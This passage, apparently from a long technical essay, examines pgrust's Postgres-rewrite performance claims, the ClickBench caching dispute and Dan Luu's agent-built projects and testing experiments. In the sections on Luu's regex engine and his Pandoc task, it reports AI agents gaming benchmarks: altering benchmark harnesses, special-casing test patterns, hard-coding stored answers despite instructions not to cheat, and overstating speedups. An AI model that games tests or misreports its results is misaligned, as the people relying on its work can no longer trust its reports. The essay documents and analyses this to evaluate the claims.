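Threads also let pgrust manage memory for the whole server. In Postgres, an administrator sets `work_mem`, the amount of memory that each sort or hash table may use before it moves data to disk. If 200 connections each run three sorts with a 64-megabyte limit, Postgres could use 38 gigabytes. A low limit avoids this but slows large queries even when most of the memory is free. In version 0.4-beta, according to Malis, operations can keep taking memory while some is available, and pgrust moves a query's data to disk only when memory runs low. The cache for table data also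 grows and shrinks.

pgrust's handling of queries that run short of memory is new, and Malis lists it as a known limitation. On small machines, or when the queries are very large, some analytical queries move intermediate results to disk and slow down, and pgrust may refuse to run a few. The October speeds therefore apply only when there is enough memory.

### Storing data by column

ClickBench's table has 105 columns and takes up about 75 gigabytes as text. Postgres stores each row's values together, so to average one column it has to read pages that also hold the other 104. A columnar database stores each column separately and reads only the one it needs. If that column holds 4-byte numbers, 100 million of them take up 400 megabytes.

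Columns also compress well, because neighbouring values resemble each other. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, a compressed columnar table may fit in memory when the row version doesn't. In that case, Postgres has to read from disk on every run, even a "hot" one.

pgrust's columnar format is called pgrcolumnar. In August users had to choose it for each table, and ordinary tables remained the default. So the 300 times compares a columnar table in pgrust with a row table in Postgres, and someone who switches databases without changing the tables shouldn't expect anything like it.

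Feng objects to this baseline because extensions that put an analytical engine inside Postgres can also be hundreds of times faster than plain Postgres. One extension, pg_clickhouse, passes entire queries to a ClickHouse server. ClickHouse, which makes the extension, says it runs ClickBench only slightly slower than ClickHouse itself. Postgres users willing to run a second database could therefore already get most of the speed that pgrust offers in a single database.

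Changing data takes more work with columnar storage, because adding one row to this table means writing to 105 places. Malis says that version 0.4-beta handles inserts, updates and deletions quickly, but gives no measurements in the announcement. He also added a columnar index, which keeps the data in columns alongside an ordinary row table. The index is probably the most convenient option for an existing application, but it will take extra disk space and presumably slow down writes, since pgrust has to keep it up to date.

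### The sum of 500 million numbers

Once the data is in memory, the speed depends mostly on how much work the processor does for each row. On August 3 Malis published an explanation on malisper.me that uses a very simple query, `SELECT SUM(col) FROM my_table`, on a table with the numbers from 1 to 500 million. He timed it in Postgres, then wrote a miniature query engine in Rust and improved it step by step:

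| Version | Time | Time per row |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres 18.4 | About 20 s | 40 ns |
| Miniature of Postgres's engine | 1.3 s | 2.6 ns |
| Rows in batches | 480 ms | 1.0 ns |
| Scan and sum in one loop | 358 ms | 0.7 ns |
| SIMD instructions | 135 ms | 0.3 ns |

He ran all of them on one AWS c8g.4xlarge, a virtual server with 16 processor threads. He kept the data in memory and turned off Postgres's parallel queries.

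Postgres processes a query one row at a time. It builds the query out of nodes, each with a function that returns the next row. The sum node calls the scan node, adds the number it gets back, and repeats this 500 million times. This makes it easy to combine nodes in any order, but the processor has to look up which function to run on each call, which prevents many of its usual shortcuts.

If the scan node returns numbers in batches of 1,024, the sum node makes about 490,000 calls instead of 500 million. Each 8-kilobyte batch fits in the processor's fastest cache.

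**Operator fusion** combines the scan and sum nodes into one. When they are separate, the scan still copies each batch into a buffer for the sum node to read. The combined node can add the numbers without copying them first. Malis admits this is cheating, because he wrote the node for a query he knew in advance.

SIMD instructions do the same operation on several values at once. On this processor, one instruction can add two pairs of 64-bit numbers. Malis also keeps several running totals, so the processor can start one addition before the previous one has finished.

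Compilers often make this last change, but not for decimal fractions, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Malis's whole numbers have the same problem after about 134 million rows, when the total passes 2^53 and the format can no longer represent every whole number. An engine that uses SIMD for such sums may therefore return answers that differ from Postgres's in the last digits, which matters for a database tested by comparing answers.

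The three improvements make the miniature almost ten times faster, which is normal for these techniques. In an article on vectorised execution, ClickHouse cites gains of 4 to 30 times in the research on an earlier database, MonetDB/X100.

The gap between Postgres and the miniature is even larger, a factor of 15, because the miniature leaves out so much of what Postgres does. Malis says locking and extracting values from Postgres's storage format are two of the things that slow Postgres down most. Postgres stores each of these 8-byte numbers with 28 bytes of overhead, so its table takes up about 18 gigabytes, compared with 4 for the Rust array. Part of that overhead lets transactions run at the same time, though some of it is wasted on a query like this. Malis says the comparison isn't like for like.

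Postgres's 20 seconds didn't include reading from disk, because Malis had chosen a table that fits in memory. If the data were on a disk that reads one gigabyte a second, Postgres would need at least 18 seconds to read its table and the Rust program 4 seconds to read its array. The best version would then be about five times faster than Postgres instead of 150 times, and nearly all of that gain would come from the smaller format.

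### Compiling every query

Nobody can write a fused loop by hand for every query that users might send. *Incremental Fusion*, by Wagner, Kohn and colleagues, describes the two designs that fast analytical engines have settled on. One processes batches with general-purpose code, and the other uses a just-in-time (JIT) compiler to generate specialised code for each query.

Postgres has had a JIT compiler since version 11. It uses LLVM, a large compiler toolkit that produces good code but takes a long time compared with running a short query, so Postgres compiles a query only when the planner estimates that it will be slow. Malis's compiler took about five microseconds, so pgrust could compile every query.

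If an uncompiled query takes 40 nanoseconds per row and compiling makes it five times faster, each row takes 32 nanoseconds less. A compiler that takes five microseconds makes up that time after about 160 rows, while one that takes 50 milliseconds needs about 1.6 million. The lower figure fits Malis's October claim that queries on ordinary row tables can run up to five times faster once they cover more than a few hundred rows.

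He got this speed with a technique called copy-and-patch. The compiler contains short templates of machine code, or stencils, with blanks in them. To compile a query, it copies the stencils it needs and fills in the blanks. Malis demonstrates it with a small engine for regular expressions. One of his stencils checks whether the next character is the expected one, and its comparison instruction looks like this in hexadecimal:

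```
template:          7100013F
filled in for b:   7101893F
filled in for a:   7101853F
```

On the pattern `b(an)*`, which matches "b", "ban", "banan" and so on, the compiled code was 12 to 20 times faster than his simple interpreter and about as fast as a version he had written for that one pattern.

#### Did AI make this possible?

Malis draws a general lesson from the experience in *How AI Changes the Economics of JIT Compilers*, a malisper.me post later retitled *JIT Compiling Code in 5μs*. Some programmers say that AI doesn't help much because writing code was never the hard part. Malis agrees for some kinds of software, but he thinks writing the code was the hard part of JIT compilers. They would speed up many programs but are rare, so he infers that they used to cost too much to build. He had never written assembly code himself. He gave an agent the compiler's general design, and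 the agent worked out the instructions. Luu quotes this argument in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*.

I think Malis is right about the effort involved but overstates how rare such compilers were. He writes that no production-ready database has its own JIT compiler and that all of them use LLVM or generate C or C++. But QuestDB has compiled query filters directly to machine code since 2022. Before pgrust, a developer also wrote a copy-and-patch compiler for Postgres itself and found the interface for plugging one in "really simple", according to an article in Postgres Weekly. Specialists could already build such compilers, and now Malis has built one without being a specialist.

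That makes the code harder for him to check, and Rust's compiler can't check it for him because Rust's memory guarantees don't cover machine code that a program generates while it runs. In the post's example, the compiled code saves its place in a list each time it goes around the `(an)*` loop. The list has room for 4,096 entries, and the code never checks whether it is full. Given a "b" followed by 4,096 copies of "an", the code writes past the end of the list. His longest test input had 2,049 characters, too short to reach that point. This is the kind of mistake that led Malis to choose Rust, though the engine is a demonstration and not part of pgrust.

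### One query through Gravity

Copy-and-patch limited how fast the compiled code could run. Processors work fastest on values in registers, a few dozen slots inside the processor, and a compiler that joins ready-made pieces of code can't plan how to use the registers across a whole loop. For version 0.4-beta, Malis replaced copy-and-patch with Gravity, a query engine with a more conventional compiler.

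In his October 29 post, Malis follows one query through pgrust. From ClickBench's table, the query selects visits to pages with "google" in the URL. It groups them by user and minute of the hour, then returns the ten largest groups, each with its row count and alphabetically first URL.

Gravity keeps Postgres's parser and planner. The plan for this query has four nodes, which scan and filter the table, group the rows, sort the groups, and keep ten of them.

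**Pipeline graph.** Gravity then divides the plan wherever one step has to finish before the next can start. For example, pgrust can't pick the largest groups until it has counted every row. The first of the three resulting pipelines reads the table and fills a hash table with groups, the second picks the top ten, and the third sends them to the client. The first does nearly all the work and is the only one that Malis's example doesn't mark as serial.

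**Intermediate code.** Gravity turns each pipeline into one function in a small language that resembles assembly but uses the bracketed notation of Lisp. The first pipeline becomes a single loop, roughly like this:

```
for each row:
    if the bit for this row's URL is 0, skip the row
    work out the minute from the time
    if user and minute are the same as in the current group:
        keep the smaller URL code
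        add 1 to the count
    otherwise:
        save the group in the hash table and start a new one
```

The loop replaces the separate scan, filter and grouping nodes, as in the hand-fused sum. It also doesn't process any text, because pgrcolumnar keeps a dictionary of the distinct URLs and stores a 4-byte code in each row. pgrust can search each distinct URL for "google" once and record the result as a bit, so the filter only has to look up that bit for each row. pgrust can also find the alphabetically first URL by comparing codes, provided the dictionary is in Postgres's sort order.

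pgrust keeps the current group in registers, so consecutive rows for the same user and minute don't touch the hash table. If the rows arrived in random order, pgrust would get the same answer but lose most of that benefit. It computes the minute by multiplying by precomputed constants and discarding the low digits, because processors multiply much faster than they divide.

**Assembly.** Finally, Gravity translates this code into instructions for the processor. Adding 1 to the count typically becomes a single instruction. The earlier compiler supported only 64-bit ARM processors, but the intermediate language let Malis also support x86, which Intel and AMD processors use, and WebAssembly, which runs in browsers.

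### "Light speed"

Programmers usually make software faster by repeatedly finding and improving the slowest part. Malis objects that programmers who work this way can't tell whether they are 20% or 100 times away from the best possible speed. To set a target speed for Gravity, he first had Claude write standalone Rust programs that each answered one analytical query by reading pgrust's columnar files directly, without SQL. These programs ran about four times faster than databases like ClickHouse. Malis then looked through them for techniques Gravity could use, and aimed to get Gravity within 20% of their speed on any query.

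If the programs were four times faster than ClickHouse, an engine 20% slower than those programs would be about 3.3 times faster than ClickHouse, which agrees with what Malis announced.

Other database developers have used the idea before. Cockroach Labs describes a "speed of light" benchmark for multiplying 65,536 numbers by two, in which the minimum code took 19 microseconds and the row-by-row operator took 760 microseconds. That program is trivial, but writing a fast one for each of many complicated queries would have taken an expert a long time. Agents now make this practical.

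Gravity nearly matched its target, a hand-written loop, on the sum of 500 million rows. The loop took 285 milliseconds on one core, and Gravity took 286 to run the same sum as SQL. So the general machinery of a database adds almost no time to this query. Gravity may still be short of the hardware's limit, since in August a loop with SIMD was more than twice as fast as a plain one. Malis also reports that Postgres took 80 seconds, about 280 times as long as Gravity, but in August it took 20 seconds for what appears to be the same sum. He may have changed the machine or the type of number. The August figure is probably more reliable, because it comes with a full description of the test.

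Malis uses "light speed" to mean the speed of the best program Claude wrote. A physical limit would depend on the amount of data and how fast memory can deliver it. Thomas Neumann, who develops the research database Umbra, calculates such a limit in Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026). For a standard set of 22 queries, his machine needs at least 280 milliseconds to move the necessary data from memory, and Umbra takes 540. No ordinary query engine could be 22 times faster than that, so he didn't believe a report that a new system was.

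### Where the 300 times comes from

Malis credits the query engine in version 0.2 with a factor of about 10 in the 300-fold speedup. These gains multiply, so everything else accounts for a factor of about 30. He said in July that columnar storage is only part of what makes a database fast, and that good parallelism and fast hash tables accounted for much of ClickHouse's advantage.

With its default settings, Postgres uses at most three processes for a query. On a machine with 16 processor threads, a database that kept all of them busy could gain a factor of roughly five from parallelism. The remaining factor of six would have to come from differences in storage, hash tables and disk access. The proportions vary by query, and Malis hasn't published measurements that separate them.

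Very little of pgrust's speed comes from Rust, since the c2rust translation was no faster than Postgres and the June port was much slower. Feng makes the same point about the July claims, because the storage, execution method and parallelism had all changed along with the language. The best evidence for Rust is an April test in which Malis found its regular expression library ten times faster than Postgres's, though he warned on malisper.me that such gains applied to very specific situations. That gain also came from a well-optimised library, which the agents didn't use in the June port, where they rewrote Postgres's own regular expression code instead.

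The design changes would work in C too. ClickHouse and DuckDB, the engine inside some of the fast extensions, are both written in C++. The rewrite helped by giving Malis a codebase where two people could make all of these changes within a few months.

### The dispute over ClickBench

The October claim that pgrust is three times as fast as ClickHouse is the least certain. Milovidov's allegation of cheating was about the results for a preview of version 0.4. *2回目だけ速い理由を、pgrust の後続版と ClickBench の cache ルールからほどく* (technews, 2026), a secondhand Japanese article published the day after the beta, reports that one query took 10.8 seconds the first time, 11 milliseconds the second and 5 milliseconds the third, then about 11 seconds again after a restart. The article says the preview's entry was deleted.

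A hot run is supposed to be faster, and ClickBench allows some caching. Suppose a query counts the rows whose URL contains "google". A database may record that a block of the table has no such rows and skip it next time, but it still has to read the other blocks and count the matches. If it stores the number of matches in each block, it only has to add up a few numbers. The rules forbid storing the answer, and storing these counts is close to that.

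The timings alone can't separate the two. At 4 bytes per row, the URL codes take up 400 megabytes, and reading them in 5 milliseconds would require 80 gigabytes a second. Neumann's desktop machine reaches 54. So on similar hardware pgrust can't have read the whole column, but permitted skipping could explain this if few URLs contain "google". A description that technews quotes for the hot runs of three queries is more damaging: "pure fold over cached verdicts — ZERO columns touched". If the database read no columns, it wasn't redoing the count. The article also reports that the preview rejected some other queries on the same table with an error, which would be odd for a general-purpose engine.

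The beta Malis released is a different version from the preview. Its documentation describes three separate caches, each of which users can turn off. He says it handles every Postgres query and type. The preview's problems may be gone, but the public result that would have supported the new claim is also gone. The accusation doesn't concern version 0.2 or the sum of 500 million rows.

Someone could also overfit to a benchmark this way unintentionally. Neumann's post is about another project, GenDB-V, whose agents worked out how the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows and used this to guess where each matching row would be. The code checked its guesses and was formally verified, so the answers were right, but deleting a single row could have made it run very slowly. Jiale Lao, one of GenDB-V's developers, replied that an engine may fairly exploit properties that its own storage guarantees,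 but agreed that it should not exploit accidental patterns from the generator.

By that standard Gravity's URL dictionary is fair, since pgrust creates it for any table. The "light speed" method still carries the risk Neumann describes, because Claude optimised programs for particular queries and Malis took ideas from them. The seriousness of the risk depends on which queries he used. He calls them "a corpus of analytical queries", and the one he explains in detail runs on ClickBench's table.

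The code is now public, so anyone can test this. They could replace "google" with another word, load the rows in a different order, or add a few rows between runs. They could also write 43 new queries for the same table and run them with caching turned off. An engine that compiles good code for any query should stay about as far ahead of ClickHouse as before.

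## Luu's own projects

Milovidov complained that pgrust looked faster on a benchmark than it really was. Luu had already seen this happen with a project of his own. In August he found that a regular-expression engine, which an agent had spent a month speeding up, owed its good score to overfitting and cheating. The engine is one of four projects he offers besides pgrust as examples of what one person can now build:

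| Project | Luu's time | Result | How he checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex engine (FRE) | A few minutes to start it | Slower overall than Rust's main regex library, faster for some uses | Tests the agent hadn't seen |
| ripgrep fork | A few minutes | About 7% faster on typical long searches | His own past searches |
| Rust toolchain | No separate figure | "Huge" gain on builds from scratch, "moderate" on rebuilds | No published measurements |
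| Azul AI | About 5 hours to superhuman, about 20 to strongest | Apparently the strongest Azul player at the time | Games against people and other programs |

Luu connects the first three with the news that OpenAI would run its best models on chips from Cerebras, which run AI models unusually fast. He looked at what would cause delays on his computer if the model became 10 to 100 times faster, and found that text search and compiling Rust would be among the main causes.

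### The regex engine and the trouble with benchmarks

Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, work on FRE in a loop. He gave it rebar, a large collection of regex benchmarks, and told it not to overfit by making changes that would help only on those benchmarks. Otherwise he mostly left it alone to see what would happen. After two weeks FRE roughly matched Rust's regex library, and after another two the agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times faster.

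Luu then tested FRE on a holdout, a set of tests that the agent hadn't worked with. These were the benchmarks for ripgrep, a program that searches files for a pattern. FRE was ten times slower than the Rust library, and some searches took so long that he gave up on them. When he told the agent that it would also be judged on a holdout, the gap shrank to 2.4 times, or 4 times on the searches he thought mattered most.

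The rebar score was wrong too. The agent had changed how the benchmarks called FRE, which allowed shortcuts that the other engines didn't get. Luu corrected this and let the agent continue, with these results:

| Stage | FRE against Rust's library on rebar |
|---|---|
| Agent's first report | 1.4 times faster |
| After Luu's correction | 1.5 times slower |
| After a few more hours of optimisation | 1.28 times faster |
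| After he removed more cheating | 1.4 times slower |
| After another night | 1.5 times faster, by the agent's account |

One of the later tricks involved the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$`, which matches an entire text. Every text contains exactly one such match, so FRE returned the count without reading the text. The count was correct, but the benchmark was supposed to measure how fast an engine scans the text. Luu found this and other problems in about a minute, so there are probably more.

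People have always been able to pick a flattering test, but cheating on a large suite used to take skilled engineers a lot of work. Luu gives the example of Sun, which found a compiler change that made one program in a standard processor benchmark 12 times faster. Now someone can get a similar result with a few minutes of typing, perhaps without realizing it. Luu says he sees such a misleading claim at least once a week, often from a startup or a project that has rewritten something in Rust.

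He is also wary of averages. The 1.4 figure is a geometric mean, which gives every benchmark equal weight. If an engine is eight times as fast on one test and half as fast on another, its geometric mean speedup is two, but someone who only runs searches like those in the second test will find it slower. Luu says he knows too little about how people use regexes to choose better weights.

Luu's main precautions are to keep a holdout, tell the agent that it exists and check some of the individual results himself. These help, but the comparison still has problems. Andrew Gallant maintains rebar, ripgrep and Rust's regex library, so the library has probably had years of tuning for searches like those in the holdout. But Luu ran the tests on a processor with special instructions that FRE had code for, which he admits arguably favours FRE. A holdout also becomes less independent if someone keeps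 reporting the scores to the agent. Luu meant to write the post in half an hour and warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong.

### Faster searches and faster builds

In October Luu described FRE as an engine he can adjust to beat general-purpose libraries on any workload he cares about. The published evidence comes from one workload, the ripgrep searches that Codex ran on his laptop over about a month. According to *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, one search in a hundred took about a minute or longer, and the slowest took nearly two hours. The patterns were long, with a median of 55 characters, because agents often search for many function names at once.

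FRE can compile a pattern into machine code, which may take several seconds but can make the search itself faster. Luu had an agent build this into a copy of ripgrep. The copy starts searching with the ordinary matcher, compiles the pattern in a separate thread, and switches to the compiled version when it is ready. Short searches get slower because compiling takes up a thread they could have used, but Luu cares more about long ones.

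A few very simple long searches ran two to four times faster. On representative searches where the compiler was worth using, the gain was about 7%, or four seconds off a search that takes a minute. For complex patterns, Rust's library often has a cleverer algorithm, while FRE's compiler falls back on a naive one.

In a separate test, an agent tuned FRE's ordinary matcher on some of Luu's past searches, and he measured it on others. After one round it was 2% faster than standard ripgrep. The gain is small, but the test is closer to what Luu wants to know than rebar was. About 94% of the patterns occurred only once, so the agent couldn't do well by memorising them. But the searches all came from Luu's own projects, and one of the longest patterns apparently came from work on FRE itself, so the gain may disappear when he works on something else.

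Luu, who worked on the index behind the Bing search engine, calls the project arguably silly because an index would speed up repeated searches much more. He wanted to see whether a few typed sentences could now replace specialist work, and a 7% gain is reasonable evidence that they sometimes can.

The Rust toolchain is harder to judge because the only evidence is Luu's own account, which gives no timings and doesn't list the projects he compiled. He reports a huge improvement for "cold" builds, which compile everything, and a moderate one for "warm" builds, which reuse earlier work. He says the gains were limited because he avoided changing the compiler's front end, the part that reads and checks the code. Someone working in one copy of the code mostly does warm builds, so the moderate gain probably matters more to them, but agents that keep making new copies may do many cold builds.

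### The Azul AI

Azul is a board game in which players take coloured tiles from a shared supply and use them to fill rows and columns on their own boards. Language models don't play it especially well. In *Azul and LLMs*, Kamdar (2026) had several of them play a few hundred games, and a conventional search program beat them all. Luu instead used GPT-5.1 and 5.2 to write a program that plays Azul.

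Luu's program combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. It learns by playing against itself. Luu knew nothing about board-game AIs when he started, and he later concluded that every direction GPT had suggested was bad. When he named a technique from a paper he had read, GPT often wrote something that only looked like that technique. He had to learn enough to notice and correct these errors.

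Measuring progress was difficult too. The usual shortcut is to play each version against earlier ones and calculate an Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. But a new version can exploit patterns in the old one's play without improving against other opponents. Luu says a program can appear to gain 1,000 or 2,000 points this way and be no better against people. He also had no superhuman program to test against.

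At one point Luu's program nearly always opened in column 2, the best column on average. As a result, few of its training games reached a point where another column was nearly full, and it didn't learn how valuable finishing one could be. Luu thought lowering the program's score for column 2 would treat only the symptom, so he had the training process copy some games partway through and rearrange their columns. A nearly full column 2 might become a nearly full column 4, for example. The program learned to finish column 4, then to build toward it earlier, and eventually to vary its openings. The change also made the rest of its play more robust. Luu had seen another developer tell Claude to block individual terrible moves, which left that program's other bad moves in place.

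Luu thinks his program's biggest advantage over its rivals was speed. He estimates that each doubling of speed was worth about 100 Elo points. If 16 threads made the search 16 times faster, that would be four doublings, enough to win about 91% of games against an otherwise identical program. The real gain is smaller because threads partly repeat each other's work. GPT picked unsuitable threading methods more than once, until Luu spent half an hour reading about them himself.

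Luu calls the program superhuman at matched time controls, meaning it beats the best people when both sides have the same time to think. His best evidence is a comment from the Azul world champion, who said the program seemed stronger than him and that "with limited time on my end, i stand no chance". The champion added that a real test would need slower, turn-based games, so his comment is better evidence about fast games than slow ones.

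The claim that it was the strongest Azul AI is a little less certain. One rival AI had won a season on the site Board Game Arena, which voided the result because using a program is cheating. Nobody could play against that rival afterwards, so Luu compared the two AIs by their results against people.

Claims about puzzle solvers are easier to check, because anyone can confirm a solution by replaying its moves. In *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, Healey (2026) describes using about 430 subagents to build a program that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. He ran it and the best rival on the same hardware. Given ten minutes per level, his program solved 10 more of the 3,272 levels in one standard collection than the rival did, and 18 more of the 10,043 in another. The agents could still have tuned the solver to those collections.

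### Cangussu's stronger AI

By October, Gabriel Cangussu had built an Azul AI that "demolishes" Luu's and, as far as Luu can tell, took substantially less time to build. Cangussu used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. After talking to him, Luu concluded that these models understand board-game AIs much better than GPT-5.1 and 5.2 did. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gives September 1 as Fable 5.1's release date, so Cangussu could have used it for two months at most.

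Better models are a likely reason for the difference, but Cangussu may also have known more at the start or worked more efficiently. Luu's program gave him a target and the strong opponent that Luu had lacked, and Luu had already described the problem with self-play ratings in July. Even with the same models, the second person to build a very strong Azul AI should need less time than the first.

Luu's own repeat attempts make a better comparison. In his July post, he describes trying the task again with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Without guidance, they suggested many of the same bad ideas as the earlier models. Fable, Anthropic's newer model, also failed without guidance, but after 15 to 20 corrections it could work effectively in a loop on its own, which the other two couldn't. Luu had learned a lot about board-game AIs by then, but he brought the same knowledge to all three models, so that knowledge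 doesn't explain why Fable did better. This is fairly good evidence of progress between models, though it comes from one person and one game.

### A few hours instead of a year

Luu estimates that he brought the regex engine, ripgrep fork and Rust toolchain to his "works for me" standard in a few hours instead of a year or more. If a working year has 2,000 hours and the projects took three hours, the speedup is more than 600 times.

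Luu never tried to build these tools without AI, so the one-year figure is a guess. Programmers often misjudge how long a project will take, and this guess includes time to learn several subjects from scratch. A proper control would have similar programmers build the same tools to the same standard, with and without AI.

The Azul AI comes slightly closer to having a control, which is a thesis on what Luu considered the second-strongest Azul AI. In August he guessed that he had spent a hundredth of the time that project took, which would put the thesis project at about 2,000 hours. But he based his guess on reading the thesis, and a student has goals besides building a strong player as quickly as possible.

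Luu had argued in July that such ratios mean little. Someone who drives 20,000 miles a year could claim to save 6,000 hours compared with walking, but nobody would walk that far. Similarly, Luu would probably have installed an existing index or put up with the wait rather than spend months on a slightly faster ripgrep.

The hours also leave out Luu's earlier experience and the agents' time, which was a month for FRE. Luu says he knows nothing about regexes or compilers, but he could draw on a decade of testing and measuring at Centaur. Someone without that background might have believed the agent's first report and published its claim that the regex engine was "40% faster" than Rust's.

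"Works for me" is also easier to meet than it may sound, because the builder only has to fix the bugs that affect their own use. Luu made an online version of the card game Scout for his friends, on free hosting, and considers it working if they don't run into bugs while playing. His Rust toolchain only has to compile his own projects, while a public one would have to handle other people's code on many kinds of machine and keep up with new versions of Rust.

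## Experiments on how well agents build and test software

Luu did each of his own projects only once, and he corrected the agents when they went wrong. In September he published an experiment in which agents did the same task thousands of times with nobody correcting them. He varied their instructions about testing to see whether any led to more correct programs.

### Implementing Zstd

Agents had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust. They worked from the published specification without internet access, and Luu scored their programs on tests the agents couldn't see. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at two effort settings, medium and xhigh.

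He wrote 26 versions of the prompt. The default had no instructions about testing. Most of the others named a technique, a testing library or a formal verification tool such as Kani or Lean, and one just added "Make no mistakes". He also tried four skills. He ran each of these 30 conditions 80 times at each effort setting, for a total of 4,800 runs. The main score was the share of runs in which the program passed every hidden test.

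In Luu's ranking, 21 conditions did worse than the default and eight did better, but none did much better. One of the eight was "Make no mistakes", and Luu couldn't tell its runs apart from the default ones, so a lead that small is probably luck. If about half of the runs passed, two conditions would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to rule out chance with much confidence. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order.

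Smaller experiments can mislead badly. Luu had earlier tested "caveman mode", which makes agents write tersely to save money. After two runs of one task, the average cost was $12.45 with it and $40.38 without. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21.

Some instructions also raised costs without improving results. Hegel is a library for property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should always hold and the library generates inputs that might break it. Agents kept rereading Hegel's official skill and reference guide, which take up over 20,000 tokens. Giving agents the skill cost 26% more at medium effort and 41% more at xhigh than just telling them to use Hegel, and their programs were no more correct.

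### Why the instructions didn't help

Agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a little of the technique Luu had asked for:

| Instruction | What agents did in 160 runs | Rank against the default |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | None wrote two full versions to compare; 135 compared something smaller | Below |
| QuickCheck (property-based testing) | 63 checked only one property | Below |
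| Test-driven development | 67 had a failing test before writing much code | Below |
| Fuzzing | 10 generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs | Below |
| Audit the finished code | 152 did, and 151 reported a problem and changed something | About the same |
| Kani | One found a bug that mattered | Slightly above |

One common bug shows how an agent could use a powerful tool and still get the code wrong. Zstd stores a certain number in two bytes, and the decoder has to combine them:

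```
correct:   byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
wrong:     byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

The wrong version replaces the last addition with a bitwise OR. The two versions give the same answer when `byte2` is 0, so a test with a small number passes. If `byte1` is 0 and `byte2` is 1, the correct answer is 32,768 but the wrong version gives 32,512. In one condition, agents with solvers of the kind Kani uses proved things about this calculation and still wrote the wrong line. A solver would have found the difference at once if the agents had used it to compare their line with the specification.

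Agents using Verus, a tool for proving Rust code correct, didn't apply it to any of their Zstd code. One of their proofs assumed that three distances fit within a window and then concluded the same thing.

Agents were good at naming the risky parts of Zstd, such as the requirement that a decoder read some of the data in reverse order. In one run the agent identified this risk, worked out the right answer independently and audited its code. The code still read the data in the wrong order, but the test passed because the data was a palindrome. These agents lacked the habit of choosing test inputs that would reveal wrong code.

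#### Test-driven development

In test-driven development, or TDD, a programmer writes a failing test and then the code that makes it pass. Luu had predicted, with only 55% confidence, that TDD would do worse. Agents using TDD wrote about twice as many tests as usual, but some of the important ones were weaker. For example, zstd can split compressed data into four streams, with a small table that records where each one starts. They tended to test this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass.

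Yossi Kreinin, who commented on a draft, suggested that people who write tests first know less about which parts will be hard. That may be right, but Verus agents wrote the same weak test without being told to write tests first. Most TDD agents also didn't work in the small steps that TDD advocates recommend. So the result is evidence against telling GPT-5.6 Sol to use TDD, but much weaker evidence about TDD itself.

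#### What worked a little better

A five-line skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest. It tells agents to list likely mistakes before they start and to choose tests that would reveal those mistakes. It also tells them to recheck risky parts with a fresh context, though they almost never did. The skill's lead could be luck, but its advice addresses the failures in the other runs.

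A skill's overall score doesn't always show whether the skill helped. One skill, from a collection with 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, scored almost as well as the default. But in 16 of its 160 runs, agents opened it late or not at all, and all 16 programs passed every test. In the runs where agents actually used it, the score was below average.

In his own work, Luu looks at an agent's first tests and types a few more sentences to the agent, which he says often gets good results quickly. His experiment didn't allow this, so it measures what agents do unsupervised.

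### GPT-6 Astra, IMAP and Pandoc

By October the task was too easy. Luu reports that GPT-6 Astra passes all the registered Zstd tests in more than 99% of runs, whatever the instructions, at about $1 per run. In a related experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, described below, he put the cost of a Zstd decoder at about $20. The settings differed, so the cost may not have fallen by exactly a factor of 20, but it clearly fell a lot.

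Once every condition scored 99% on Zstd, Luu could no longer use it to tell whether an instruction helped. He moved to IMAP, the standard that mail programs use to read messages on a server, and to Pandoc, where even GPT-6 Astra never fully succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't implement IMAP effectively, and TDD did worse than average there too.

### Which programming language to use

The $20 figure comes from Luu's test of the popular claim that agents work more cheaply in dynamic languages, which don't require programmers to declare types. One source for the claim is a comparison on tiny problems, which took an average of 109 tokens to solve in Clojure and 70 in J. Luu instead had GPT-5.6 Sol write a complete Zstd decoder in many languages, with 40 programs per language at each of two effort settings.

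At medium effort, the common dynamic languages did slightly better. At the higher ultra setting, neither group did better, and J's advantage disappeared. Programs in more popular languages tended to be cheaper to produce and more correct, but the correlation was only weak to moderate. Programs in individual languages often failed for odd reasons. For example, 36 of the 40 Clojure programs failed tests at medium effort because agents used a conversion that rejects byte values above 127, while only five did at ultra.

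For a second task, Luu adapted the Pandoc task from ProgramBench, a public benchmark. This time he gave agents some of the tests and hid others. Some agents wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers, even after he told them not to cheat. Others wrote code that handled small variations of a test but little else. When he told them about the hidden tests, their scores on the visible tests fell and their scores on the hidden ones rose, much as with his regex engine.

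The Pandoc programs are also some of the best evidence for Malis's choice of Rust. A quick check found memory errors in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. Luu thinks agents could find and fix many of these errors without much human effort, but that doing so would make the C and C++ versions much more expensive than the Rust one.

Luu's third task had a much worse specification, the rules of the board game *Guards of Atlantis 2*. Players have to learn from online discussions which rules to take literally. Agents scored about zero in every language. Luu could score them because he and another player, Pedro Oliveira, had each built a version of the game with AI and compared the two, which exposed about ten bugs in each. Few programmers get a specification as clear as Zstd's, so an agent's success on Zstd may be a poor guide to how it would handle an ordinary customer request.

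Luu had agents set up the language experiment, and he says they made over 100 mistakes that he had to have fixed. One let agents in the assembly condition write their program in C and submit the compiler's output. He expects that more remain, but these matter less for his main conclusion, that one broad claim about languages is false, than they would for a ranking of languages.

### Evidence on what models can build

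Part of Luu's claim about a growing gap between building and checking is easy to support, because models have clearly become better at building.

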